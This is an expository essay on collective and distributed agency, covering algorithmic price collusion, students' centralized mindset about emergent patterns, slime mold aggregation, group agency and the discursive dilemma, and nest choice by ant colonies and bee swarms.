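High prices could therefore begin as a side effect of a technical choice. If sellers then keep the software because they notice the extra profit, the beneficiaries are selecting it. If they choose software because they expect it to restrain competition, the result is at least partly by design. Prices may look the same in all three cases. Lee cites evidence that profit margins at German gas stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the effect came from the interaction between the two stations, but leaves open whether anyone intended it.

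Antitrust law generally depends on finding an agreement, as Lee notes, so it can miss harm that arises without one. But a real cartel can also go unnoticed because its behavior could have an innocent explanation. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment submitted identical sealed bids to public buyers. Competing sellers of a standard product often match each other's published prices, so identical prices can occur without a plot. But here executives had been meeting in secret. For some equipment, they took turns submitting the lowest bid, on a schedule they called the "phases of the moon", which made a fixed market look competitive. Insiders' testimony exposed the arrangement. In 1961, after guilty and no-contest pleas, a judge fined 29 companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and sent seven executives to jail.

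Similar evidence in the RealPage dispute would be messages in which landlords promised to follow the software's recommendations if their competitors did. The US Justice Department alleged in 2024 that landlords had given RealPage confidential data, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. If so, the landlords had a connection that Calvano's programs lacked, though sharing data is not by itself a promise to raise rents. A judge has canceled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District of Columbia's own case against RealPage and several landlords, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

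## Why do people miss agents that have no center?

When people see an orderly pattern, they tend to assume that someone or something is in charge of it. The education researcher Mitchel Resnick calls this tendency the centralized mindset in *Decentralized Modeling and Decentralized Thinking*. His standard example is a flock of birds. In most flocks, each bird responds only to the birds near it, and the one in front just happens to be there, but most people assume that it leads the others.

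The assumption that purposeful behavior needs a leader can cause people to misplace agency, as when they think that an ant queen chooses the nest. It could also cause them to miss agency, because people who find no leader may conclude that the behavior has no purpose. The evidence that people imagine leaders is much stronger than the evidence that they take this further step. Most studies of the centralized mindset use things like traffic jams, which have no goals, so they can't show whether people overlook goals.

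### Traffic jams and termites

Resnick developed StarLogo, a programming language in which students write rules for thousands of simulated creatures and watch what the creatures do together. High-school students came to MIT for eight to ten sessions, usually in pairs. Two of them, Ari and Fadhil, were learning to drive and decided to simulate a one-lane highway. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the speed limit. Cars also slowed down for a police radar trap, and a jam formed behind it, as the students expected. When only a quarter of the cars had radar detectors, the traffic looked exactly the same, because each car that slowed down also slowed the cars behind it.

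The students then removed the radar trap. Fadhil predicted that the cars would spread out evenly and travel at a constant speed. None of the other students who saw the program expected a jam either, but jams formed. "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there," said a student named Frank. Fadhil suspected that the cars' different starting speeds were responsible, but jams still formed when all the cars started at the same speed. They disappeared only when the cars also started equally spaced, so small differences in spacing had been enough to start a jam.

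Another student, Callie, worked with Resnick on a program in which 1,000 termites gathered 2,000 scattered wood chips. A termite that bumped into a chip picked it up, and a termite already carrying a chip put it down when it bumped into another one. Callie and Resnick both doubted that this would work, since termites would also take chips away from piles. After 2,000 steps there were about 100 piles, and after 20,000 steps there were 34, with an average of 44 chips each. The number of piles can only fall, because termites put chips down only where they find other chips, so a pile that disappears can never start again.

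Resnick reports that students at first almost always assumed that patterns had centralized causes, and that they put something in charge when they wanted to create a pattern. Most later became interested in decentralized explanations, though they often struggled to use them. When Resnick suggested telling the termites where to take the chips, a student named Callie called the idea boring.

These observations cover a few students and have no comparison group. Resnick suggested projects, challenged the students' assumptions and helped with the programming, so the conversations may have changed their thinking as much as the models did. The traffic predictions are also weak evidence of a belief in leaders. One student, Ramesh, expected the cars to "adjust themselves to a uniform distance from each other", which is order without a leader. The students were wrong about what causes disorder. Resnick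 (1994), in *Learning About Life*, allows for this by saying that people expect patterns to arise "by lead or by seed", where a seed is something already in the surroundings, such as a broken bridge that holds up traffic.

Other observations fit the idea of a leader better. In an earlier project, children wrote programs in which several simulated characters sent each other messages, and they always put one character in charge. One child called it "the teacher" and another "the mother". Resnick also cites interviews by the psychologist David Leiser with Israeli children aged 8 to 15, nearly half of whom thought that the government set all prices and paid all salaries.

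Resnick thinks people learn this assumption from experience, because it is often right. Farmers plant neat rows of corn, choreographers plan ballets, and most families and classrooms have someone in charge. People also experience themselves as single actors, although many interacting processes make up a mind. If he is right, the centralized mindset is a reasonable expectation that people apply too widely.

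### Confusing the parts with the whole

Ari and Fadhil's traffic jams moved backward along the road, although every car in them was moving forward. Wilensky and Resnick (1999), in *Thinking in Levels*, attribute the surprise this caused to a confusion of levels, where people expect a whole to behave like its parts. Suppose each car in a jam occupies 7.5 meters of road, and one drives away from the front every two seconds. The front of the jam then moves back 7.5 meters every two seconds, or 13.5 kilometers per hour. If cars join the back at the same rate, the jam stays the same length even though the cars in it keep changing.

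Experts can confuse levels too. A visiting computer scientist who saw the program suggested that Los Angeles has so many accidents because its jams move backward while its cars rush forward. A colleague objected that cars crash into other cars, not into jams. The two spent half an hour sorting out the problem.

In another program, simulated slime mold cells released a scent and moved toward wherever it was strongest, so they gathered in clusters. Each cell normally sniffed in three directions. Wilensky and Resnick asked about two dozen people, including MIT researchers, what would happen if each cell sniffed in five. More than three-quarters answered incorrectly, and most expected fewer and larger clusters. The clusters became smaller and more numerous. Many people had reasoned that the cells were trying to get together and would do this better with a sharper sense of smell. But the cells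 were only following the scent, and cells that followed it well found neighbors sooner and needed fewer of them to form a stable cluster.

These people attributed to each part a goal that seemed to belong to the whole, which is a false alarm. The same confusion between part and whole can also cause a miss, as when someone watching single ants overlooks the colony's choice of nest.

### Why the mistake survives teaching

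*Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, by the psychologist Michelene Chi (2005), explains why some scientific misconceptions are so hard to correct. In what she calls a direct process, such as the circulation of blood, the parts have different jobs, often act in a set order, and serve the function of the whole. In an emergent process, such as dye spreading through water, all the parts behave in the same way at the same time, and none acts in order to produce the pattern.

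Dye can spread through water without any molecule heading for clear water. Suppose the left half of a tank contains 80 dye molecules and the right half 20, and one molecule in ten crosses the middle each second. In the first second, eight cross to the right and two to the left, so the right half gains six. When each half contains 50, five cross in each direction, and the color stops changing although the molecules keep moving. Students often describe the process differently. In *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023), which presents PAIR-C, a later version of Chi's theory, one student says the particles move because "they want to even out".

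Chi argues that students mistake emergent processes for direct ones. Students who imagine a leader bird behind a flock's V-shaped formation give it a special status and assume that it intends the formation and produces it by guiding the others, as would make sense in a direct process. By contrast, a student who thinks that blood picks up oxygen in the heart only needs to learn that this happens in the lungs. In one study, eighth graders changed 77 percent of their incorrect statements about circulation after reading a text that addressed them. But students who have no concept of an emergent process fit each new fact into the wrong kind of explanation.

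The 2023 version of the theory takes the features of direct thinking from students' mistakes, then largely reverses them to describe emergent thinking. The theory's fit with those mistakes is therefore not independent evidence for it. Experiments on teaching are a better test, because the theory predicts that students will benefit from learning about emergent processes in general.

*Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders’ Experiences to Reveal Understanding* (Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska, 2014) describes a 2012 experiment by Chi and colleagues. Students who had a general lesson on emergent processes and then a lesson presenting diffusion as one of them scored about one standard deviation higher on the final test than students who had neither. Because the groups differed in both lessons, the result does not show how much the general lesson contributed.

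Su, Chi and Nagashima (2026), in *Applying the PAIR-C Framework to foster deep understanding and address misconceptions*, randomly assigned 50 undergraduates to learn about natural selection through either PAIR-C or traditional Darwinian principles. Both groups used simulations, but the PAIR-C group's misconceptions declined more. This is stronger evidence than the StarLogo case studies, and suggests simulations help more when a lesson also explains how patterns emerge. Such lessons may help partly by making students think harder. In *Learning from self-explaining emergent phenomena*, students learned more about diffusion by explaining it to themselves than by reading about it.

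Grotzer and colleagues also found that children can explain some patterns without invoking a leader before being taught to. They interviewed eight fourth and sixth graders about familiar situations, such as a cafeteria getting noisier or children spacing themselves out on a rug. Before the lessons, 114 of the 156 classified statements, or 73 percent, were decentralized. Afterward the figure was 78 percent, not a significant change. One fourth grader explained that each group in the cafeteria talks louder so its members can hear each other over the rest.

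Eight pupils are too few to show how common this kind of thinking is. They also explained patterns that the interviewer had already described, whereas Resnick's students had to predict patterns they had not seen. Still, the results make it unlikely that children lack the idea of order without a leader. They seem able to use it when they know from experience what each participant is doing, and people have no such experience of life as an ant.

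Lessons about emergence might even make people more likely to miss an agent. In Chi's account, the parts of an emergent process pursue at most local goals, and nothing intends the overall pattern. That is right for dye spreading through water but may be wrong for an ant colony. A student who learned to stop looking for a goal whenever there was no leader would no longer see an agent in the dye, but might miss one in the colony. Experiments on diffusion and natural selection cannot detect this error, because neither process contains a distributed agent.

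### The search for founder cells

Biologists studying slime molds looked for a leader. The cells live separately while food is plentiful. When food runs short, tens of thousands of them gather into a single body, which crawls to a better place and forms a stalk topped with spores. For many years, biologists believed that special "founder" or "pacemaker" cells started the gathering by sending out a chemical signal.

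Researchers had some evidence for initiator cells in slime molds. In 1959 Sussman and Ennis, in *The Role of the Initiator Cell in Slime Mold Aggregation*, described earlier experiments in which the number of gathering points rose in proportion to the number of cells. In small samples, it also followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when rare events occur independently. From these results, researchers had concluded that there must be "specially endowed individuals" among the cells. Sussman and Ennis also noted the recent discovery of a cell type that looked different from the rest.

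The counts alone do not justify that conclusion. Suppose one cell in 2,000 is a founder and each dish contains 1,000 cells. The dishes will average half a gathering point each, so about 61 percent will have none, 30 percent will have one, and 9 percent will have more. But the percentages would be the same if all the cells were alike and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a gathering point. In that case, the cell that started one would have done so by chance, like the bird that happens to be at the front of a flock, and would not be a special kind of cell.

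The mathematical biologists Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel offered an explanation without founders. In *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability* (1970), they treated the gathering as the point at which an even spread of cells becomes unstable. A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Let a be the density of cells at each point along a line and c the concentration of the chemical that attracts them. Each cell releases the chemical at a rate f, and the chemical breaks down at a rate k. Its concentration settles where release balances breakdown:

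fa = kc, so c = (f/k)a

Cells wander at random, which tends to carry them out of crowded places, and they also move toward higher concentrations of the chemical. If D measures the wandering and χ the strength of the attraction, the net flow of cells is

J = −D(da/dx) + χa(dc/dx)

Substituting the expression for c gives

J = (χaf/k − D)(da/dx)

If the quantity in the first brackets is negative, cells flow away from crowded places, so crowds disperse. If it is positive, cells flow toward crowded places, so any slight crowding grows. Suppose that χaf/k starts 10 percent below D, and hunger then makes every cell 20 percent more sensitive to the chemical. χaf/k rises to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times D, and the cells start to gather. This version ignores the spreading of the chemical, which matters less for broad crowds than for narrow ones. As with Huygens's clocks, a gradual change in the coupling produces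 an abrupt change in behavior, and no cell has to differ from the others.

But researchers kept assuming for about a decade that special cells were necessary. They began to accept the alternative in the early 1980s, after further work by Cohen and Hagan. In a 1985 book that Resnick quotes, Keller recalled that biologists had embraced the pacemaker view so enthusiastically that the question seemed "in some sense foreclosed". She warned that "we risk imposing on nature the very stories we like to hear."

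Keller was describing resistance to her own model, and some of it may have been ordinary caution, because her equations showed only that slime molds could gather without founders. But that was also a reason to stop assuming that founders existed, and biologists apparently kept assuming it.

### Agents at the wrong speed

The perceptual cues that make something look like an agent may also work badly for collectives. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner reported that, across four studies, people, animals, robots and animated figures seemed to have more of a mind when they moved at about the speed of natural human movement.

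Many collectives act much more slowly or quickly than this. An ant colony may take hours to choose a nest, a firm may pursue a market for decades, and pricing programs can respond to each other in a fraction of a second. If the bias extends to collectives, people should tend to miss agency in all of these. The studies do not show that it does, because they concerned things that people could watch moving, unlike a firm.

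Even an unbiased observer could miss an agent because it acts too slowly or too quickly. If an ant colony needs a day to find a way around an obstacle, someone who watches for a minute will see only ants walking about. If a group of programs gets around an obstacle in a millisecond, an observer may see the result but not the adjustments that led to it.

Time-lapse film is one way to separate these explanations. Researchers could show some people a colony choosing a nest at normal speed and show others the same events sped up, then give both groups the same written account of what each ant did. If the people who watched the faster film saw more of a mind in the colony, the difference would be due to pace and not to missing information. The researchers would also need a film of something without a goal, such as drifting sand, because speeding that up might also make people see a mind where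 there is none.

### Groups that people treat as minds

People have no general difficulty attributing a mind to a group. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-off* (2012), Adam Waytz and Liane Young studied how people judge groups, including companies. The more of a mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its individual members. They also saw groups they credited with more of a mind as more cohesive and more responsible for their collective actions.

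This trade-off suggests one reason people might miss a distributed agent. If people attend to a group's mind at the expense of its members' minds, then attending to the members could make the group harder to see as an agent. But the finding concerns how much of a mind people attribute to groups already named for them, so it does not show whether watching ants one at a time would stop anyone from noticing the colony.

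*The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* (2014) tested whether people think of a group's mind as separate from its members' minds. In one experiment, people sometimes said that a group had a mental state even though they denied that any of its members had it. They therefore did not need to find a person who held the group's belief or desire. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that people can recognize only agents with a center.

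In a second experiment, people had their brains scanned while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups or predicted what each would do. Regions used to think about other people's minds were about as active for groups as for individuals. This suggests that people use similar processes for both, though the same regions could be supporting different processes. Neither experiment shows that groups really have minds, which is a separate dispute.

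Culture also affects how readily people treat a group as the agent. In *Culture and the Construal of Agency* (1999), Tanya Menon, Michael Morris and colleagues compared newspaper reports about "rogue traders", employees whose unauthorized trades had caused huge losses. American newspapers wrote more about the individual trader, and Japanese ones more about the organization. Menon and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to explain a badly adjusted team member's behavior.

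Both kinds of report could be accurate, since a trader can break the rules in a bank that fails to enforce them. The comparison shows that people can attribute the same events to an individual or to an organization. The centralized mindset may therefore depend partly on what people learn to look for, as Resnick's explanation also implies. But the study didn't test unnamed collectives or animals, so it doesn't show that people in East Asia would be less likely to overlook an ant colony's goals.

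### What makes a collective noticeable

In the studies where people are most willing to credit groups with minds, the questions already have a company or another group as the subject of a sentence. The name lets people think of the group as one thing, and a named group usually has a clear boundary between members and outsiders. But people who watch ants or cars have to work out for themselves which individuals belong together and whether they are doing anything as a group.

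A name and a boundary therefore seem to help people notice a collective, but these studies cannot show which matters more. Companies also have chief executives and spokespeople, so a visible leader might help too, even when people do not mention one. A boundary may not have to be physical. In the "wolfpack" experiments, separate darts with no name or leader seemed to be hunting together because they all pointed at the same disc. They were not hunting together, so a feature that helps people notice real collectives can also lead them to imagine one.

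The evidence that people rely on a visible leader to recognize an agent comes largely from informal observations and the history of slime mold research. Both show that people look for leaders more clearly than they show that people miss agents without them. The evidence on pace comes from controlled studies, but those studies tested individual figures. People also readily say that slow-moving companies make plans, so pace may matter mainly when people watch an agent, and much less when they judge it from a description.

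A direct test would vary all four features in the same simulated colony. Some people would see it with a name, some with a boundary around it, some at human speed, and some with one ant that looked like a leader. Researchers would block the way to the best nest and ask people what the colony would do next. Their answers would show whether they expected it to keep pursuing a goal, even if they hesitated to say that a colony "wants" anything. Repeating the test with a second colony, whose ants moved in similar patterns but did not search for another route, would show whether the same features also made people see a goal where there was none.

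## When is a group an agent in its own right?

People's readiness to credit companies with minds doesn't show companies have them. Philosophers who think some groups are agents have therefore looked for conditions that a group meets or fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. The best-known account is List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011). In an interview, Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), List gives the three familiar conditions: an agent represents its environment, has goals and can pursue them.

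List's example of a group that is not an agent is a crowd flowing through a public space. Such a crowd can have properties that no single person in it has, such as the lanes that often form when people walk in opposite directions. But each person is going somewhere different, and the crowd as a whole has no destination. If the police close an exit, some people will go round and others will go home, but the crowd as a whole will not try to reach the other side.

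A bakery company can meet all three conditions. Its accounts and sales figures represent its situation, its board decides to open shops in three more towns, and its managers sign the leases. If one lease falls through, the company looks for another site. Different people may hold the sales figures, the plan and the power to sign, with none of them knowing everything the company acts on. Unlike the crowd, the company has procedures that turn what its members know and want into decisions and get members to carry them out.

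A group can pool information well without being an agent. List describes a study from the 1990s in which Nicholas Miller, a social-choice theorist, graded multiple-choice exams and added an imaginary student who always gave the class's most popular answer. The imaginary student scored much higher than the average real student. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But the imaginary student is not an agent, because it is a statistic with no goal that the right answers could serve.

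### Three judges and two questions

List and Pettit's main argument begins with a problem about voting. Suppose a court must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, the builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it. Three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
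| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the judges hold that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it, and that the builder is not liable, even though each judge's own views are consistent. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes a case in which a defendant should get a retrial if either the first trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses by two votes to one, but two of the three judges favor a retrial.

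In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can remove the difficulty if it meets three requirements. The rule must work for every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are linked as the judges' are, any such rule will sometimes give an incomplete or inconsistent set of answers.

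A group therefore has to give up either agreed reasons or the majority's verdict. The judges could vote only on liability and find for the builder, but the court would then have no agreed reasons to apply to the next case. Or they could vote only on the contract and the breach, and apply the law to the results. The court would then find the builder liable, although two of its three judges think the builder is not.

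A group that votes separately on three premises can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit imagines workers who own their firm and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the equipment would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. If each of three workers doubts a different point, every point passes by two votes to one and the firm buys the equipment. In a direct vote on the purchase, all three would have voted against it.

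List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat the group as an agent. The court's opinion depends entirely on the judges and their rule, so the group needs no mysterious mind of its own. But nobody can infer the court's view on liability from the judges' own views on liability. A lawyer can better predict the court's next ruling from what it has already accepted and what follows from that. Here the intentional stance works when applied to the court but fails when applied to each judge on the same question.

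However, the argument shows only that a group's judgments can differ from its members', not that the group has the goals that the word "agent" implies. A spreadsheet that applied the same rule to three questionnaires would also return "liable", and a panel that meets once and disbands is not much more of an agent than the spreadsheet. There is a stronger case for calling a group an agent if it makes many decisions over the years, notices when they conflict, and changes some of them so that it can keep pursuing its original goals.

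### Explaining groups by their members

Individualists think that statements about what a group intends are really about its members. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that "The villagers built a bridge" means only that each of the villagers, and nobody else, contributed to building the same bridge. The sentence has the same grammar as "Maria built a bridge", which can suggest that the villagers form a single builder. If they built it on purpose, then on Ludwig's analysis each intended that they build it together by a shared plan. Similarly, he holds that when a company signs a lease, a person signs it, and the people concerned accept a rule that makes this signature bind the company.

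Michael Bratman has worked out what shared intentions would involve. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, explains the account with two pairs of people walking down Fifth Avenue. One pair are taking a walk together and the other pair are strangers who happen to keep pace, though for a while the two pairs may look exactly alike. According to Bratman, two people are walking together if each intends that they both walk, by way of the other's intention and with plans that fit together. Each also keeps this intention only as long as the other does and responds to what the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Asarnow argues that small children and some animals, which don't form long-term plans, can still act together in a similar way. Neither account requires the two walkers to make up a third agent.

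Individualists can also point out that members may try to steer a group. Suppose Judge B wants the builder to win but sees that the court is going to find the builder liable. B believes that the contract is valid, but can vote that it is not. The court then finds the contract invalid by two votes to one, and the builder wins. The court ruled this way because of what B wanted and how B expected the others to vote, but someone who treated it as a single reasoner would conclude that it had doubts about the contract.

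Some empirical evidence also supports the individualist side. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a test of the discursive dilemma that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that theories of how to combine judgments are about designing institutions, not about what kinds of agent exist. If real groups rarely end up with opinions their members don't share, the dilemma gives social scientists little practical reason to attribute separate opinions to groups. The proof still holds, because it concerns what voting rules can guarantee.

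Even if members' intentions produce everything a group does, the group may still be an agent, just as a person is an agent although neurons produce everything the person does. But members, unlike neurons, have their own plans for the group, as Judge B did. The group's goals predict its behavior well only when its procedures stop a few members from changing the result to suit such plans. One way to test this is to replace the members. If a firm still honors its contracts after its entire staff has changed, no particular person's intentions explain why. Ludwig could accept this and say that each new employee forms the necessary intentions on joining. He and List and Pettit would then expect the firm to do the same things, and would disagree mainly about whether to call it an agent.

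### Goals that people share without saying so

Many social patterns have neither a voting procedure nor an agreed plan. *Implicit Coordination* (Martens and Roelofs 2019) describes a case that resembles a boycott, though nobody called for one. A brand's sales suddenly drop after news of its bad business practices, although similar news had made no difference before. This time a few people stop buying, and talk about it convinces others that everyone around them is avoiding the brand. They cut back too, partly to do the right thing and partly to look good.

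Martens and Roelofs place cases like this on two scales. One measures how far people share an aim, and the other how far each acts because others do:

| Case | Shared aim | Acting because others do |
|---|---|---|
| People taking a shortcut wear a path across a lawn | None | None |
| Campaigners promote the same idea, unaware of each other | High | None |
| Everyone suddenly buys onesies | None | High |
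| People each do what all of them wish nobody did | Opposed to the result | High |
| Shoppers drift away from the brand | Partial | Partial |
| Shoppers join an organized boycott | High | High |

Acting because others do is a form of coupling, and the onesie fashion shows that there can be a lot of coupling without a common goal. A person who buys a onesie usually doesn't care whether onesies become more popular, and may even hate the fashion. The campaigners do have a common goal, but each would carry on in the same way if the others did not exist.

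The drifting shoppers are an intermediate case because, according to Martens and Roelofs, the intentions that guide people's behavior can differ from the ones they report. A shopper may say, "I don't buy things that are produced unethically," but would have kept buying the brand if nobody else had minded. The shopper's real aim is closer to "we should stop buying this". Martens and Roelofs say such people act "quasi-jointly", since their aims overlap and each is more likely to act because others do, but they do not meet all of Bratman's conditions.

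This account predicts that shoppers could all become convinced that a second brand behaves much worse and still keep avoiding the first, because each expects disapproval only for buying that one. But a mere fashion would persist in the same way, so this would be evidence of coupling and not of a shared aim. Shoppers' reactions to friends quietly going back to the first brand would be better evidence, since those who share the aim should be disappointed, while those who were only following the crowd should be relieved.

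The idea is useful for social criticism because it allows for something between a side effect and a conspiracy. It is also easy to misuse, since a critic can attribute a hidden aim to people who deny having it. Martens and Roelofs avoid this when they discuss whether people who kept using a racial slur as the name of an American football team were implicitly working to preserve a white-centered culture. They describe what would make this true but say they cannot show that it is. Even a shared aim would not make the shoppers a group agent by List's standard. They have no way to pool what they know or reconsider together, so persuading them one at a time could fail.

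### How an ant colony picks a nest

Ants do not vote or report their intentions, so researchers have to judge a colony by its choices, and one way is to test whether those choices are consistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, adding bad cocoa to the menu should not change that preference. People and other animals often fail this test, because adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original options makes that original option look better.

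Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tried the same test on colonies of *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant so small that 50 to 200 of them can live in a nutshell. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes their 2009 experiment, in which 26 colonies chose between two nests. One was dark, which ants like, but had a large entrance that is hard to defend. The other had a small entrance but was too bright. The colonies split about equally between them. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest like the second but even brighter, and these made no difference to the colonies' choices.

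Single ants can choose less consistently than colonies. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared isolated *Temnothorax* ants with whole colonies given the same choice between two nests. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on whether they had come across an unattractive decoy, but the colonies did not. The colony's preference was therefore not just a scaled-up version of a lone ant's.

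A colony may be less easily misled because most of its ants know of only one nest. Suppose 60 scouts each find one of two good nests at random, and half the visitors to each nest accept it. Then 30 scouts visit each nest and 15 accept it. If there is also a decoy that only one visitor in ten accepts, 20 scouts visit each of the three nests, and 10 accept each good nest while 2 accept the decoy. The decoy draws scouts away from the good nests, but those two remain level because no ant has compared them with it. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a model in which ants accept or reject nests without comparing them reproduces the way real colonies choose.

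This division of labor can make a colony less accurate than a lone ant when the choice is easy. When one nest was much darker than the other, lone ants picked the darker one 90 percent of the time and colonies at most 80 percent, according to National Geographic's *Madness of Crowds*. A lone ant that visits both nests can use a large difference between them, but a colony commits once enough ants have gathered at one site. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites earlier findings that similar nests slow a single ant's move but speed up a colony's.

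The colonies' consistency may also be weak evidence that they are sophisticated. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups in which an option attracts more support the more it already has. If 60 ants favor one nest and 40 another, weak feedback might send 60 percent of new recruits to the first. Stronger feedback, proportional to the squares of these numbers, would send 69 percent. In the model, the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. With strong feedback, adding an option can therefore change which one the group prefers. Slime molds, which have strong feedback, fail the consistency test that the ants, which have weak feedback, pass. By this account, neither result is much evidence of whether the group is rational.

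Consistency is a poor test of agency, since people are agents and fall for decoys. Evidence that a colony changes how it pursues a goal is more relevant. Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* describes an experiment in which colonies had experiences where only one feature distinguished good nests from bad. When the feature was entrance size, the number of colonies preferring a nest with a small entrance rose from 10 to 17 out of 26. When the feature was light level, the number preferring the darker nest rose from 16 to 19 out of 28. The second change is small enough to be chance. The first suggests that a colony, unlike a marble in a bowl, can change what it looks for in a home based on experience.

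### Bees that interrupt each other

A honeybee swarm faces a harder problem because it has only one queen, so all the bees have to settle in the same place. Scouts that find a good cavity return to the swarm and advertise it by dancing, and other scouts go to inspect it. If two cavities are equally good, the two groups of dancers could stay the same size indefinitely.

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Thomas Seeley and colleagues showed how the bees overcome this. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and put different paint marks on the scouts that visited each. Dancing scouts often received "stop signals", in which another bee butts the dancer with its head while buzzing briefly, and dancers that received enough of them stopped dancing. The signals came mainly from scouts with the other box's mark. *A Simple Threshold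 Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* mentions that foraging bees that have met danger at a food source also use a stop signal against dancers advertising it.

Seeley and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process. For two equally good sites, let a and b be the shares of scouts that support each one, and let u be the share that support neither. Then

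da/dt = γu + ρau − αa − σab

db/dt = γu + ρbu − αb − σab

The terms stand for scouts that discover a site themselves (γ), scouts that dancers recruit (ρ), scouts that lose interest (α), and scouts that stop because of signals from the other side (σ). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b)

The stop signals cancel out because each side silences the other equally, but they matter because they increase u, the pool of scouts that either side can still recruit. One site's lead grows if ρu is greater than α and shrinks if ρu is smaller.

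Suppose γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and α = 0.25. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 40 percent of scouts on each side and 20 percent uncommitted. Since 0.20 is less than α, any lead dies away and the deadlock lasts. With σ = 1, an even split would leave 41 percent uncommitted, so any lead grows until one site has about 72 percent of the scouts and the other about 3 percent. The deadlock breaks once σ exceeds about 0.18.

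As with Huygens's clocks, the change is abrupt, and no bee has to know that there was a tie. Nicolis and colleagues point out that models of decisions in the brain are similar, in that groups of neurons build up support for different options and often inhibit each other. This removes one reason for doubting that a swarm could be an agent, because it shows that a decision can consist of coupled parts influencing each other. But the same equations could describe two rival fashions, so they cannot establish that the swarm has a goal. Better evidence is that the swarm then acts on the decision. It stops advertising, flies to the chosen site and moves in.

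### Parts, suppliers and passengers

If a colony or a firm is an agent, it must be possible to say what belongs to it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, criticizing the idea that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, have argued that being coupled to a thinking system does not make something part of that system. They call the mistake of assuming that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. A pencil does not start doing arithmetic when a mathematician picks it up. Similarly, the metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms up, but the room is not part of that expansion. Defenders of the notebook idea, such as the philosopher Andy Clark, reply that their case rests on what the notebook does for its owner and not on coupling alone.

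The strength of something's coupling to a group can be a poor guide to whether it is part of the group agent. Some beetles live in ant nests and get the ants to feed them. Their behavior is closely coupled to the colony's, but they play no part in finding a new nest. A scout ant does, because the colony's choice depends on what she reports and on whether she stays at a site long enough to be counted. Similarly, the bakery company's flour supplier may respond to its orders every morning, while its lawyer hears from it twice a year. The lawyer is still the better candidate for a part of the company, at least while representing it, because the lawyer acts on the company's goals and the supplier acts on its own.

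Adams and Aizawa's argument only rules out a bad reason for counting something as part of an agent, and doesn't settle whether a colony's ants make up an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde go further by requiring that an agent regulate its own coupling. Huygens's clocks don't meet this requirement because the beam fixes the strength of their coupling. A clock that loosened its own mounting whenever synchronization made it run slow would come closer to meeting it.

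An ant colony does something like this, changing how it responds to possible nests according to its own need for one. Few of its ants search for a new nest while the current one is intact, but when it breaks, scouts go out and begin recruiting. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2003 that colonies in harsh conditions also commit to a site when fewer ants are there, so they move sooner but choose less accurately. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde also require that an agent's activity help to keep it in existence and that its standards of success come from this. The colony fits these requirements well too, since it may die if it fails to find shelter.

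The bakery company regulates its coupling deliberately. It can change suppliers, raise prices, close a shop or stop answering a newspaper's calls. It is less clear whether its standards of success are its own, because its revenue keeps it going but its owners can close it while it is profitable. A company that several builders set up to construct one stadium and then dissolve is not trying to survive, but it may represent its situation, pursue its goal and find ways round obstacles, which is all that List's conditions require. It seems reasonable to call it an agent for as long as it lasts, since we can predict from its goal what it will do if a crane breaks or a subcontractor quits. By contrast, a shell company with a registered name, a bank account and no staff has no way to find out about the world, and other people carry out whatever is done in its name, although the law treats it as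 a person.

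## How can one test whether a single system is an agent?

A company's minutes and contracts show what it is trying to do, but many systems can be judged only by their behavior. Finding a goal that the behavior serves does not show that a system is an agent, because there is always such a goal, as with the lectern that supposedly wanted to stay where it was. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note that even a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described an even simpler case, in which every outcome is worth zero to the system. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal.

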